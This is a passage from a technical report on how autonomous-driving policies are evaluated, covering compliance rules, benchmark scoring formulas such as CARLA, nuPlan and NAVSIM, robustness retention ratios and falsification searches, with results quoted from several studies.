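A vehicle that never moves obeys the speed limit, keeps its lane and hits nobody. In the study by Irfan and colleagues, the compressed policy that froze at the stop line also complied largely by not moving. Tuncali and colleagues' requirement against unnecessary braking limits hard braking when no collision is likely and forbids pumping the brakes. It can detect a policy that brakes unnecessarily, but a car that never sets off would still pass.

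A rulebook can include a rule against standing still, such as the one about getting blocked by an obstacle. In ScenicRules, the rule about reaching the goal is an "eventually" formula. According to the benchmark's documentation, *Falsification of Driving Systems*, users switch this rule on or off separately because it depends so much on the scenario. If a tester leaves it off, a stationary vehicle can get a nearly perfect score. Even switching it on may not change the error value much, because the rule ranks so low. If only the three comfort rules rank below it, breaking it adds 2³ = 8, whereas a collision with a pedestrian, ranked above all 18 other rules, adds 2¹⁸ = 262,144.

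Ranking progress higher would solve this but create a worse problem, since a policy could then make up for a safety breach by reaching its destination. A better solution is to keep the ranking and count the runs in which the vehicle both complied and finished, which is three out of eight for the frozen policy. The check for vacuous passes also helps, because a vehicle that doesn't move often never reaches the situation the requirement covers.

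## Measuring task performance and reading combined scores

A policy that obeys every rule by barely moving is useless, so testers also measure how far the vehicle gets and how comfortable the ride is. Many benchmarks combine these measures with safety into one score. This makes policies easy to rank, but the score alone doesn't show whether a low result came from a crash or from slow driving.

### Route completion, progress and comfort

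Route completion is the share of the planned route that the vehicle covers. It suits long routes with a destination. Recorded scenarios often last only a few seconds, so testers measure progress instead, usually as the distance covered divided by the distance a reference driver covered in the same time. The reference driver may be the human in the recording or a planning program.

If a policy's destination is the end of the recording, its scores can be misleading. In *V-Max*, a framework for training and testing policies, Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025) give the example of a recording that ends at a red light. A policy whose target is the last recorded point will stop there even if it never detected the light, so it gets full marks for progress and obeys the signal by accident. V-Max avoids this by continuing the route past the end of the recording.

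Route completion also depends on safety. In many simulators a collision ends the run, so a policy that crashes halfway gets the same 50% route completion as one that stops there for no reason. Testers therefore need to record why each run ended.

Comfort depends on acceleration and on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, calculate both from the trace. Forward acceleration is the change in speed divided by the time step, and sideways acceleration is the speed multiplied by the turning rate. Jerk is the change in acceleration from one step to the next, divided by the time step. A vehicle that goes from coasting to braking at 6 m/s² within one 0.1-second step has a jerk of 60 m/s³.

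Many simulators for training policies set no limit on jerk. Rothenhäusler and colleagues found that policies trained without a limit avoid collisions with abrupt, last-second manoeuvres that even aggressive human drivers would not make. Such a policy can have an excellent collision record in the simulator but be unacceptable in a real car. The car may also be unable to repeat the manoeuvre, because real brakes take time to build up force. Performance model 1 in Regulation 157, for example, takes 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7.6 m/s², a jerk of about 13 m/s³. An extreme jerk value is therefore a reason to doubt the policy's safety result as well as its comfort.

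Comfort limits are most useful in ordinary scenarios. In an emergency, hard braking may be the right response, and it counts against the policy only if braking earlier and more gently would have been enough.

### Trading safety against progress

Testers have to report task performance and compliance side by side because a policy can improve one at the expense of the other. In *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*, Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025) trained several versions of one camera-based policy on different collections of simulated driving. They tested the versions in 137 ordinary scenes and 20 critical ones, in which another vehicle approaches from the side or front or blocks the lane. The table shows three of these versions, with labels added for this report, and UniAD, an older policy that imitates human driving.

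| Policy | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Runs with a collision, ordinary scenes | Runs with a collision, critical scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast version | 72.0% | 35.8% | 74.7% |
| Middle version | 52.8% | 51.1% | 29.9% |
| Slow version | 16.0% | 69.3% | 17.9% |
| UniAD | 57.4% | 61.3% | 83.0% |

The fast version covers most of the route but crashes in three quarters of the critical runs. The slow version rarely crashes in critical runs, but in ordinary runs it makes little progress and still crashes 69% of the time. UniAD gives a smoother ride than the middle version, with less than half the forward jerk, but crashes more often in both kinds of run.

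Noguchi and Yamamoto also calculate two combined scores, which rank the fast and slow versions in opposite orders even though their driving is the same. The first multiplies route completion in ordinary scenes by the share of critical runs without a collision. On this score, the fast version gets 18.2 and the slow version 13.1. The second multiplies the collision-free shares in ordinary and critical scenes, where the fast version gets 16.3 and the slow version 25.2.

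A policy can make less progress without becoming safer. When Noguchi and Yamamoto doubled the training penalty for crashing or leaving the road or route, completion fell from 46.5% to 34.5%, and collisions in critical scenes rose from 28.1% to 37.2%. Twenty scenes are too few to conclude that the harsher penalty made the policy more dangerous, but there is no sign that it helped.

### The CARLA driving score

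The CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark that uses the CARLA simulator, ranks policies by a driving score. For each route,

driving score = *R* × *P*

where *R* is the percentage of the route completed and *P* is a penalty factor that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. In the classic version, which CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets out, each infraction multiplies *P* by a fixed number. For a red light, that number is 0.70. A policy that completes the whole route and runs one red light gets 100 × 0.70 = 70. A policy that drives 70% of the route without an infraction and then stops also gets 70. The first policy broke a safety requirement and the second didn't finish the job, but the score is the same.

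The current version, 2.1, has applied since March 2025 and uses a different formula:

*P* = 1 / (1 + Σ *c* × *n*)

*n* is the number of infractions of one kind and *c* is the coefficient for that kind. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* sets the coefficient for a red light at 0.40, so a car that completes the route but runs one red light now scores 100/1.4 = 71.4. A car that completes 71.4% of the route without an infraction gets the same score, so the score from the new formula still doesn't show whether the car ran a red light.

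| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | Full route with one such infraction, 2.0 | The same in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50 | 50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 60 | 58.8 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 65 | 62.5 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 70 | 71.4 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 70 | 71.4 |
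| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 80 | 80 |
| Taking over 4 minutes to get past a blockage | 0.70 | 0.40 | 70 | 71.4 |
| Driving much more slowly than nearby traffic | up to 0.70 | up to 0.40 | 70 at worst | 71.4 at worst |

The first six rows are safety requirements. The last two mainly concern task performance, so even *P* alone does not measure compliance. A policy that waits too long behind a broken-down van loses as many points as one that runs a red light. Leaving the road has no coefficient. The policy just gets no credit for the part of the route it drove off the road, so driving a stretch along the pavement lowers its score no more than leaving that stretch undriven.

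CARLA changed the formula because participants had found that they could raise their score by stopping early. Under the old formula, a policy that runs one red light in every tenth of a route would score 10.3 if it stopped after 30% of the route but only 2.8 if it finished, because each red light multiplies the whole score by 0.70. Under the new formula, it would score 13.6 after 30% and 20 at the end.

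Stopping early can still raise a policy's score, although according to CARLA's announcement it will no longer work. The announcement is right when infractions are spread evenly, as in this example, but not in general. A policy that drives 90% of a route without an infraction and then stops scores 90. If it continues and hits a car in the last tenth, it scores 58.8. A developer who knows that the policy is bad at the kind of junction ahead can therefore gain by making it stop.

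CARLA advises against comparing results from 2.0 and 2.1 because the new formula raises scores overall. A reader could recalculate an old result from the number of infractions of each kind and the distance driven, but not from the final score alone. Average completion and average penalty don't help much either, because the overall driving score is the average of the route scores, which usually differs from the product of those two averages. For example, if one route has 100% completion and a penalty of 0.5, and another has 20% completion and a penalty of 1, the average driving score is 35, while the product of the averages is 45.

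### The nuPlan and NAVSIM scores

Two other benchmarks, nuPlan and NAVSIM, start from recorded traffic and combine their terms differently. Some terms multiply the whole score, so a zero in any of them makes the score for that scene zero. The rest go into a weighted average. NAVSIM's original score is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), named after PDM, the rule-based planner that won nuPlan's closed-loop challenge in 2023. The second version of NAVSIM uses an extended score, EPDMS. The table gives the published terms, with weights in brackets.

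| Score | Gates | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, closed loop | no at-fault collision, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction, making progress | progress (5), time to collision (5), speed limit (4), comfort (2) |
| PDMS | no at-fault collision, staying on the drivable area | progress (5), time to collision (5), comfort (2) |
| EPDMS | no at-fault collision, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction, obeying traffic lights | progress (5), time to collision (5), lane keeping (2), comfort (2), consistency of comfort between successive plans (2) |

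Written out, with every term between 0 and 1, the formulas are:

nuPlan = gates × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16

PDMS = gates × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

EPDMS = gates × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × comfort + 2 × consistency) / 16

EPDMS also ignores a breach if the human driver in the recording committed it too, for example by crossing a line to get round a parked lorry.

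Most of the gates are safety requirements, so a policy can't make up for a serious crash by driving faster in the same scene. This is a clear advantage over CARLA's formula. The only gate that isn't a safety requirement is nuPlan's progress gate, which measures task performance and gives a stationary vehicle a score of zero.

The weighted averages combine safety requirements (time to collision and the speed limit), task performance (progress and comfort), and lane keeping, which has elements of both. In nuPlan, a run loses 2 of the 16 points if it gets half the points for the speed limit, if the ride is uncomfortable, or if the vehicle makes only 60% of the expected progress. Each of these runs scores 87.5 out of 100, but only the speeding run broke a safety requirement. In EPDMS, a run loses 5 of the 16 points for a near miss that fails the time-to-collision term, the same as for making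 no progress at all. A rulebook avoids these trade-offs by ranking requirements instead of adding them up.

Each gate also affects only the score for its own scene. Benchmarks average scores over thousands of scenes, so if a policy crashes in one more scene out of every hundred, its average falls by at most one point. It can regain that point by driving slightly faster in the other ninety-nine.

### Four policies under two tests

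Li and colleagues tested four end-to-end policies, which turn sensor data into a path or controls, with the CARLA Leaderboard and their own method, CCTest. They used version 1.0 of the Leaderboard and four sets of routes. The table gives their results for Longest6, a set of 36 routes, each about 1.5 km long.

| Policy | Driving score | Route completed | Pedestrians hit per km | Vehicles hit per km | Red lights run per km |
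|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 55.8 | 80.3% | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| TransFuser | 51.2 | 89.9% | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| LMDrive | 19.5 | 24.0% | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| MILE | 19.4 | 90.8% | 1.11 | 0.53 | 0.99 |

LMDrive and MILE have almost the same driving score. MILE finishes most of its routes but hits more than one pedestrian per kilometre. LMDrive hits no pedestrians, but it takes wrong turnings, leaves the road about once per kilometre and covers only a quarter of the distance. Engineers would have to fix different faults in the two policies, but they couldn't tell this from the driving score.

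CCTest uses short scenarios built around the borderline cases described earlier, rather than long routes. The scenarios cover merging, changing lanes, crossing at a yield sign and crossing at traffic lights. The policy under test drives every moving car, and CCTest runs each scenario five times. The result is a description of what happened, such as "safe progress", "safe but overcautious" or "hit the arriving vehicle", rather than a score.

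When merging, all four policies had relatively few accidents. MILE, TransFuser and LMDrive could not change lanes even when there was plenty of room. InterFuser could, but it crashed in 119 of 730 runs. At yield signs, all four failed more often than they succeeded, and LMDrive had only six safe runs.

Both methods found several of the same faults, including LMDrive's wrong turns, but each also found faults that the other missed. The Leaderboard recorded no merging accidents for InterFuser, TransFuser or LMDrive, whereas CCTest produced some for all three. TransFuser did badly at stop signs on the Leaderboard, but CCTest has no stop signs. CCTest also missed InterFuser's tendency to stop in the middle of the road well before a red light, which caused many of its routes to run out of time.

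Traffic lights produced the most misleading passes. In CCTest, the light turns yellow just as the vehicle has to decide whether to stop, and a fast enough vehicle can still clear the junction legally. InterFuser and MILE did well here because they drove on regardless of the light's colour. This became clear on the Leaderboard, which also has lights that have been red for some time. TransFuser stopped every time, but this is weak evidence of good judgement because its top speed was only 4 m/s, too slow to clear the 20-metre junction in the 5 seconds available.

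The methods also differ in how they assign blame for accidents. Background vehicles caused 25 of the 104 accidents in the Leaderboard's ordinary traffic, but those accidents still lower the tested policy's score. Some of the staged hazards may be unavoidable, such as a cyclist who rides into the side of the car. A crash can also lower a policy's score twice, once through the penalty and again through lower route completion if the vehicle gets stuck. TransFuser had the second-highest score on all four sets of routes, yet it caused the most accidents in ordinary traffic. On Longest6, it caused 15 accidents while following another vehicle, and no other policy caused more than three such accidents.

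Li and colleagues conclude that testers need both methods, and their results support this, though they designed one of the two. CCTest deliberately uses only borderline situations, so its failure percentages are not crash rates. The policies' top speeds were only 14 to 23 km/h, so the tests may have missed faults that appear at higher speeds.

The results don't show whether end-to-end policies are worse than modular systems, which have separate components for perception and planning. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) found many defects in four modular systems with the same method. The later paper contradicts itself, reporting more faults for the end-to-end policies in one place and comparable failure rates in another.

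### Recent results, term by term

Learned policies have improved quickly on some benchmarks. In nuPlan's 2023 challenge, the rule-based PDM beat every learned policy by a wide margin. Charraut and colleagues report that policies trained by self-play, in which copies of a policy practise against each other, have since surpassed all earlier approaches on nuPlan, CARLA and the simulator Waymax. Their own best policy completed 97.4% of the scenarios in a large Waymo dataset. Each scenario lasts nine seconds, so the remaining 2.6% means about one failure every six minutes of simulated traffic. The policy received the exact positions of other road users, which makes the task much easier than driving from camera images.

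Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PAD*, report NAVSIM results for camera-based policies with each term in its own column. They trained DiffusionDrive, a policy that produces a path by gradually removing noise from a rough one, both on recorded driving alone and with synthetic driving added. Their method, PAD, chooses the synthetic examples that should help a given policy most. The table shows results on NavTest, the standard test set. All numbers are out of 100, and higher is better.

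| Driver or training data | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | Consistency of comfort | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.4 | 90.1 | 90.3 |
| Recorded driving only | 98.2 | 96.3 | 97.3 | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.8 |
| With all synthetic driving | 98.1 | 95.3 | 97.5 | 96.5 | 76.5 | 85.5 |
| With the quarter that PAD selected | 98.3 | 96.7 | 97.5 | 96.6 | 87.9 | 88.3 |

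Adding all the synthetic driving raised the EPDMS by 0.7 points, but the policy left the drivable area in 4.7% of scenes instead of 3.7%, and comfort became much less consistent. The gain came from progress, which rose by almost nine points. Someone who looked only at the EPDMS would have chosen the policy that leaves the drivable area more often. PAD's selection brought nearly the same gain in progress with slightly better safety terms, so the policy did not have to give up safety for progress here.

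The table's totals don't match those calculated from its columns. With the published weights, the human driver would score about 94 instead of 90.3, and averaging over scenes can't explain the gap. The scoring program may treat the human driver's breaches differently in the columns and in the total. Comparisons within the table are therefore more reliable than comparisons with EPDMS values from other papers.

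NAVSIM is also not a full closed-loop simulation. On NavTest, the policy plans four seconds of driving once and cannot correct itself, so small errors cannot affect later inputs. NavHard, a harder test set, partly compensates by adding a second stage that starts near positions the first plan could have led to. Scores on NavHard are far lower. PAD raised DiffusionDrive's total there from 27.9 to 32.9, but in the second stage the policy stayed on the drivable area in only 69.7% of scenes, down from 72.2% with recorded driving alone.

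## Measuring robustness

A nominal score describes how a policy drives in the scenarios as stored. To measure robustness, the tester changes something, runs the scenarios again and compares the scores. The result depends on what the tester changed and by how much, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without a list of the changes.

Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, consider it generally impractical to measure the overall robustness of an AI system. They recommend setting separate requirements for robustness to specific conditions, each of which the system either meets or fails. In their example, a driverless train has to cope with fog and heavy rain, while a vehicle inside a factory usually doesn't. For a car, the requirement could be that the policy complies in at least 95% of cut-ins in fog with a visibility of 100 metres.

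### What testers can change

| What changes | Example in the cut-in | Planner that receives exact object positions | Camera-based policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario parameters | A shorter gap, a higher closing speed, an earlier lane change | Yes | Yes |
| Behaviour of others | The other car brakes after merging | Yes | Yes |
| Place or map | The same cut-in in another city | Yes | Yes |
| Start or control of the vehicle | The vehicle starts off-centre, or its steering is inaccurate | Yes | Yes |
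| Sensor data | Fog, dirt on the lens, a faulty laser scanner | Only as errors in the object list | Yes |

*S-RAF* (Omeiza, Somaiya et al., 2024), a framework for robustness tests in CARLA, simulates a wide range of sensor faults. It blacks out part of the image to simulate dirt on a camera, turns random pixels black or white to simulate a defective camera, and deletes the readings of some beams to simulate a defective laser scanner. It also adds a random error of up to a fixed size to each reading from the satellite positioning, the motion sensors and the speedometer.

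None of these faults can affect a planner that gets exact positions from the simulator. V-Max, by Charraut and colleagues, offers a partial substitute: it can add noise to the planner's view of the scene or hide parts of it. Such a test is informative only if the errors resemble those of a real perception system. In fog, a real system might miss distant cars, and shifting every car by a random half metre doesn't reproduce that.

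Testers can also measure robustness without sensor data by disturbing the planner's output. *DriveMLP* (2026) adds random noise to the acceleration and steering commands of two planners on nuPlan. The small errors accumulate and push the vehicle off its intended path. The paper's own planner, trained in closed-loop simulation, lost less of its score than Diffusion Planner at every noise level.

Some real conditions belong in more than one row of the table. Rain, for example, blurs the camera image and lengthens the braking distance. If a tester changes only the image, the policy drives on a road that looks wet but has the grip of a dry one, and the result will probably be too favourable.

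### Keeping the perturbed test fair

A perturbation can make a requirement impossible to meet. In the cut-in with a closing speed of 10 m/s, a tester can shorten a 15-metre gap to 12 metres and keep the "no collision" requirement. If the tester shortens the gap to 10 metres, which is below the 11.8-metre limit in Regulation 157, the requirement has to change.

*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a method for generating dangerous scenes, accepts a scene only if it runs in the simulator, it obeys the laws of physics and its other traffic follows the rules. Do and colleagues use the last condition to exclude unavoidable collisions, and give the example of a vehicle that has to drive the wrong way into oncoming traffic. But a careful driver can avoid many rule-breakers, and they also test policies against a wrong-way driver. It is better to check directly whether the collision is avoidable,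 as the regulation does.

When a robustness test alters images, the tester has to make sure that the important objects are still visible. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, darkened street scenes to look like night and ran a separate object detector on them. The detector found the relevant pedestrian in every original image and in 89.9% of the darkened ones. A policy that missed the pedestrian in the other 10.1% may have done so because the pedestrian was too hard to see.

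In *Tests and Audit Requirements*, a report from a French project on approving automated transport, Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues define robustness as the share of inputs for which a model's answer stays correct under every change up to a size ε. A very accurate model can score zero on this measure, because an attacker can often find a tiny change that fools it. The report also cites research showing that resistance to such attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to ordinary noise, blur or bad weather, so testers need to measure the two separately.

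### From reruns to a retention ratio

The tester begins with the nominal runs and changes only what the perturbation requires, keeping the route, the starting positions, the random seeds and everything else the same. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a CARLA benchmark, pairs each altered route with an unaltered one at the same location. *BLUE* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a driving model, reports 100 such pairs with an average route length of 219 metres. The 17 classes of change include irrelevant visual changes, unfamiliar obstacles, crossing animals and completely blocked roads. The correct behaviour on a blocked road is to stop, so the tester has to adapt the requirement as well as the scene.

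After the reruns, the tester divides each perturbed score by the nominal score to get the retention ratio. For example, a policy might comply in 90 of 100 nominal cut-ins, which the tester then repeats in three densities of fog.

| Condition | Runs that comply | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 90% | – |
| Light fog | 88% | 0.98 |
| Moderate fog | 81% | 0.90 |
| Dense fog | 54% | 0.60 |
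| Average of the three fogs | 74.3% | 0.83 |

The average depends on how many mild conditions the tester includes. Adding two more light fogs would raise it to about 0.89 without any change in the policy. Adding mild conditions would not change the worst case, 0.60, which depends on the densest fog in the test. Testers should therefore report both, along with the individual results, which here show that compliance drops sharply between moderate and dense fog.

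Pairing the runs also helps to separate a real effect from chance. Nine fewer runs comply in moderate fog, perhaps because 12 changed from pass to fail and 3 from fail to pass. If fog made no difference, each change would be equally likely in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. If nine runs changed to fail and none to pass, the retention ratio would be the same, but a split that uneven would occur only 0.4% of the time. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) uses paired tests to compare driving models. Each model drives 100 familiar and 100 altered episodes on the same routes and with the same seeds as the others, and the significance thresholds are stricter when there are many comparisons.

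A policy can have a high retention ratio and still perform badly. Régnier and colleagues point out that a model that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust but useless. The driving equivalent is a vehicle that never moves. The ratio is also insensitive to changes in the failure rate when the nominal score is close to 100%. If compliance falls from 99% to 97%, the ratio is 0.98, but the policy fails three times as often. The report should therefore include the nominal and perturbed failure rates next to the ratio.

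### S-RAF and three older agents

S-RAF was an early attempt to turn such tests into a ranking of driving agents. It works in four steps:

1. The agent drives a route without disturbance and receives a driving score, calculated with the older CARLA formula.
2. The agent drives the route again under several versions of one kind of disturbance, for example three types of weather. S-RAF keeps only the lowest score.
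3. S-RAF divides this lowest score by the undisturbed one. The result is a retention ratio for the worst case of that disturbance.
4. It averages the lowest scores over all kinds of disturbance. This average is the "robustness driving score", which determines the ranking.

Omeiza and colleagues tested three agents from the CARLA challenges of 2020, 2021 and 2022. The third row of the table follows from the first two, and the remaining rows give the ratios for some of the disturbances.

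| | LBC (2020) | NEAT (2021) | InterFuser (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed driving score | 12.5 | 19.5 | 54.4 |
| Robustness driving score | 8.3 | 12.3 | 34.5 |
| Overall retention ratio | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Blocked camera view | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Camera noise | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Weather | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Errors in satellite positioning | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Omeiza and colleagues conclude that robustness improved from 2020 to 2022. Their robustness driving score roughly quadrupled, but so did the undisturbed score, and the agents kept almost the same share of it under disturbance each year. The improvement therefore came from better driving in general. InterFuser has by far the highest average score under disturbance, but in its worst weather it scored about 13 (0.24 × 54.4), slightly less than NEAT with about 14.

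Severe weaknesses are also hard to see in the averages. NEAT loses almost all of its score under camera noise, yet its overall ratio is close to the other two models'. LBC has the highest overall ratio but completed only 28% of its routes on average in these tests. Omeiza and colleagues warn that it seems neither safe nor capable.

Taking the lowest of several scores makes every agent look less robust than it is. Suppose an agent's score varies evenly between 40 and 60 from run to run, with an average of 50. The lowest of three runs will be 45 on average, so its ratio to the average score will be 0.90 even if the weather has no effect. Testing more types of weather lowers the ratio further. The tester can correct for this by repeating the nominal run equally often and comparing the lowest score from each set. Because a driving score combines safety with progress, testers also need separate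 ratios for compliance and task performance.

### Bad weather and camera noise in newer tests

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compares two versions of a driving model, one with extra training on perturbed data. Both completed all three nominal runs. The version with extra training also completed all nine runs with sun, mud or wet ground, but the other failed eight of them. In the sun, it crashed every time, twice before covering 15% of the course.

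A tester who checked only whether the nominal runs succeeded would have rated the two versions equal. Three runs per condition are few, but a difference of nine successes to one is unlikely to be due to chance. The result is weaker evidence about conditions outside the test. If the extra training used the same kinds of perturbation, the model may have learned to handle those specifically.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tests whether a policy can adapt to a noisy camera while it is driving. Five policies drove ten CARLA routes with severe camera noise, with and without adaptation. Adaptation raised the driving score of all five. TransFuser++ collided on seven of the ten routes without it and on four with it. This is encouraging, but the difference is only three routes, and when the researchers tried several settings, they reported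 the one with the highest score. The order of the scenarios can also affect the result for a policy that keeps adapting, so a retest has to use the same order.

### V-Max with a disturbed start and on other maps

Charraut and colleagues tested robustness without sensor data by disturbing the first second of each drive. Recorded human drivers are usually near the middle of their lane, so a policy trained on their driving has few examples of how to return there. The table compares their reinforcement-learning policy, the rule-based planner PDM and a policy that imitates human drivers. A run succeeds if the vehicle doesn't collide, leave the road or run a red light.

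| Policy | Success, nominal | Success, disturbed start | Retention ratio | Failures, nominal and disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 97.4% | 94.5% | 0.97 | 2.6% and 5.5% |
| PDM | 93.5% | 91.5% | 0.98 | 6.5% and 8.5% |
| Imitation | 84.6% | 35.2% | 0.42 | 15.4% and 64.9% |

The collapse of the imitation policy is convincing. Once the disturbance pushes it into a position rare in its training data, it makes more mistakes that take it even further from that data. This doesn't show that imitation policies in general would collapse, since Charraut and colleagues spent little effort tuning this one.

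The difference between the other two is too small to interpret, because a drop of 2.9 percentage points in a test of 294 scenarios is eight or nine runs. The reinforcement-learning policy's nominal figures also match its results on the full validation set, including its progress to two decimal places, so its two rows may not cover the same scenarios.

V-Max also includes an adversarial test called ReGentS, which changes the paths of other road users so that they threaten the vehicle under test. It avoids implausible swerves and rear-end collisions that the vehicle could not prevent. Charraut and colleagues show one example, in which their policy moves aside for the attacking vehicle and then returns to its lane. They give no success rate because the method doesn't work in most of the recorded scenarios, for example when the vehicle is waiting at a red light or has nobody near it. A full assessment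 would first have to select the suitable scenarios, which they leave to future work. The numbers in the table therefore show how well a policy recovers from a bad start, but not how it handles aggressive traffic.

Charraut and colleagues tested the effect of location by training policies on the Waymo dataset, the nuPlan dataset or both, and then testing each policy on both datasets.

| Training data | Success on Waymo scenarios | Success on nuPlan scenarios |
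|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 97.3% | 87.7% |
| nuPlan | 76.8% | 95.3% |
| Both | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The retention ratio is harder to define here because the nominal and perturbed runs use different scenarios, and one set may be more difficult. A fairer baseline is a policy trained on the target dataset. The nuPlan policy retains 79% of that baseline's success on Waymo scenarios (76.8 divided by 97.3), and the Waymo policy retains 92% of the baseline's success on nuPlan scenarios.

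On Waymo scenarios, the nuPlan policy failed in 23.2% of runs, but it collided in only 7.3% and left the road in 1.3%. It must therefore have run a red light in at least 14.6% of runs. The two datasets may record traffic lights differently. If so, much of the apparent loss in performance comes from the data format rather than the roads.

### Six policies and a pedestrian

A policy's plan should stay the same when only an irrelevant detail changes. A policy that ignores everything would also pass that test, so Yang and colleagues combined it with a change that should matter. They took real street scenes with a pedestrian near the vehicle's path and made two edited versions of each, one without the pedestrian and one that looked like night. They then measured how far each edit moved the planned paths of six published policies. A good policy's path should move a lot when the removed pedestrian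 was in the way, and hardly at all when only the lighting changes.

For all six models, removing the pedestrian moved the plans on average only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as changing the lighting did. In the dark, DiffusionDrive planned to drive 37% faster, SimLingo 16% and LTF 12%, and their plans passed closer to the pedestrian. DiffusionDriveV2, the only one of the six with a laser scanner, planned to drive 8% slower and keep a larger distance.

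Yang and colleagues next tested whether the policies actually avoid pedestrians. In many of the 246 scenes, the car was stationary and had no reason to react, so they also gave the policies false speeds of 4 and 8 m/s. With six policies and three speeds, including the real one, this made 4,428 cases. In 787 of them, the plan made without the pedestrian in the image came within 1 metre of where the pedestrian would be, so the policy should have changed its plan when the pedestrian was in the image. They counted a response as avoidance if the plan moved by at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of clearance. Only 15 of the 787 cases (1.9%) met both criteria.

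This result is a strong warning, but it is not a crash rate because the test was open-loop. Each policy made a plan from a recorded moment and never drove it. In closed-loop simulation, a policy could still brake a moment later. The false speeds may also have confused some policies. AutoVLA, for instance, receives several successive images, which in these scenes often show a stationary car. However, the result was similar at the recorded speeds, with one avoidance in 53 cases.

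The policies that rarely hit the pedestrian mostly avoided the collision by planning short paths. DiffusionDrive planned only half the distance that the human drivers covered. At 8 m/s, it would have hit the pedestrian in 7.6% of cases when the pedestrian was visible and in 9.2% when the pedestrian was not visible, so seeing the pedestrian made little difference. If later training teaches it to drive further, it may no longer avoid the pedestrian.

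#### Does the result carry over to another city?

Yang and colleagues used 88 scenes from Boston to make seven predictions about driving in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. They fixed the predictions before they calculated any Singapore results, then tested them on 148 scenes. Four predictions held:

- For every policy, lighting had more effect than the pedestrian.
- The order of the policies by planned distance stayed similar.
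- So did their order by steadiness, meaning how little a plan moves when a harmless pedestrian disappears.
- SimLingo hit pedestrians most often.

Only 60% of the exact values stayed within the ranges measured in Boston, while the prediction required more than 70%. A test in one city may therefore help rank policies for another, but it can't replace a measurement there.

Yang and colleagues compared public rankings with how often each policy kept clear of pedestrians in Singapore. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.09 for the NAVSIM leaderboard and 0.43 for planning error on the nuScenes dataset. Steadiness in Boston matched the Singapore order more closely, with a correlation of 0.83. However, with only six policies, chance produces a correlation that strong about 6% of the time, and steadiness was the best of several measures they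 tried. Counting close encounters with pedestrians in Boston gave a correlation of 0.77 without any edited images.

### Searching for failures

A tester can have a program search for a perturbation that makes the policy fail, instead of choosing perturbations in advance. This is called falsification when the aim is to violate a formal requirement. The program runs a scenario, calculates the satisfaction margin, changes the parameters in a direction that should lower the margin, and repeats until the margin is negative.

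Suppose a policy takes 0.6 seconds to react to a cut-in and then brakes at 6 m/s². Its smallest gap is *g* − 0.6*v* − *v*²/12, where *g* is the initial gap and *v* the closing speed. The program doesn't have this formula, only the result of each run. It might proceed as follows.

| Run | Initial gap | Closing speed | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 m | 8 m/s | 5.9 m |
| 2 | 16 m | 9 m/s | 3.9 m |
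| 3 | 16 m | 10 m/s | 1.7 m |
| 4 | 14 m | 10 m/s | crash |

The crash counts against the policy because the initial gap is above the regulation's limit of 11.8 metres. At this closing speed, the policy crashes whenever the gap is below 14.3 metres, so the avoidable crashes are those with gaps between 11.8 and 14.3 metres. If a tester instead drew gaps evenly between 11.8 and 50 metres, only about one run in 15 would have a gap in that range.

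The search shows that the weakness exists, but not how often it would cause a crash on the road. That depends on how often people cut in at such gaps, and the program did not select the gaps by how common they are.

Finding no failures is also weaker evidence of robustness after a search than after random sampling. If 100 random runs contain no failure, the failure rate in that kind of traffic is below about 3% with 95% confidence. A search that finds no failure in 100 runs gives no such limit, because it may have missed the part of the parameter space where failures occur.

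According to Do and colleagues, early tools such as Breach and S-TaLiRo searched for violations of temporal-logic formulas. Adaptive Stress Testing then treated other traffic as a player that wins if the policy fails, and searched for likely failures. More recent methods use a language model to invent dangerous scenes. Do and colleagues object that a search guided only by crashes may keep finding variations of the same failure or exploit a flaw in the simulator. Such a search also gets little guidance if crashes are very rare or happen in almost every run. Their own method first examines which parts of the image influence the policy, how uncertain the policy is and how abruptly its commands change. A language model then designs scenes around the weakness this reveals.

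They combined the dangerous scenes from their method and two rivals into one test. Before any retraining, four policies completed on average between 22% and 37% of these scenes without an infraction. In the cut-ins, success ranged from 23% to 40%. RAP-ResNet, which dates from 2026, did no better overall than the much older TransFuser. To calculate a retention ratio from these figures, a tester would also need the success rates in matching ordinary scenes.

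### Harmless changes that lead to a worse route

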